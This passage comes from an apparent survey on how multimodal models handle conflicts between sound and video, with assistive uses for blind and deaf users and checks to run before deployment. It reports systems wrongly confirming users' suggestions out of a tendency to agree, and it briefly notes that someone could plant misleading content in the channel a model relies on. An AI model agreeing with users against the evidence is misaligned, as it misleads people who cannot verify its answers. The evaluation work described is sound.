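Chang and colleagues connect the wrong confirmations to the system's tendency to agree with the user. They don't show that a conflict between sound and picture caused any of these errors. The user's words may have misled the system, since a question such as "Is this the exit?" suggests an answer.

*VIABench* (2026) tests models on videos that blind people recorded. Because these users can't see the scene, their questions often don't match it. Strong open models such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5 hallucinated badly in these cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were better at correcting the user. The conflict here is between the user's question and the video, and the model should follow the video.

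A blind user has no independent way to check what the system says about the picture. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research in which blind people developed ways to verify AI descriptions but still found errors hard to detect, and sometimes overestimated the systems' reliability. It also cites a study in which people became more sceptical of AI errors when they could explore an image in layers by touch instead of hearing a single caption. Reporting the sound and the picture separately might encourage the same caution.

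Deaf users would have a similar problem with sound. Someone who asks whether an alarm is ringing can't easily tell if the model based its answer on the soundtrack or on seeing an alarm on the wall. The tests of whether models invent sounds are more relevant here than to help for blind people, although applying them to deaf users is also an inference.

In any of these uses, someone who knew which channel a model relied on most could also deliberately put misleading content in it, as Piao and colleagues note.

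### Checks before deployment

A developer can learn most of what matters from four checks, preferably run on recordings from the setting where people will use the system. The first is to test each channel alone, as *AVI-Bench* does, to see whether the model can recognise important sounds, such as an alarm, without video.

The next check is to swap soundtracks between clips and report the results separately from those on matched clips. This is more efficient than waiting for conflicts to turn up in ordinary recordings. Estimating an accuracy of around 20% to within 5 points takes about 250 conflicting clips, and if only 2% of recordings conflict, a developer would need about 12,500 recordings to find them. Some of the swaps should be plausible, such as traffic noise over video of a quiet street.

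Developers should also ask the model about both the sound and the picture in each swapped clip, in case a correction has improved its answers about one and worsened its answers about the other. Yes/no questions should be split evenly between those where the correct answer is yes and those where it is no, with a separate score for each group.

Finally, the system needs a way to report that sound and video disagree, and developers should test whether it does so. If people will ask their questions without a list of options, the OMD-Bench results suggest testing it that way. The test must also include matched clips, since a model that reported a conflict every time would get a perfect score on mismatched ones. Gemini 2.0 had the highest rate of declining to answer on OMD-Bench when every channel had been replaced, but it also declined 7.5% of the time when none had been.
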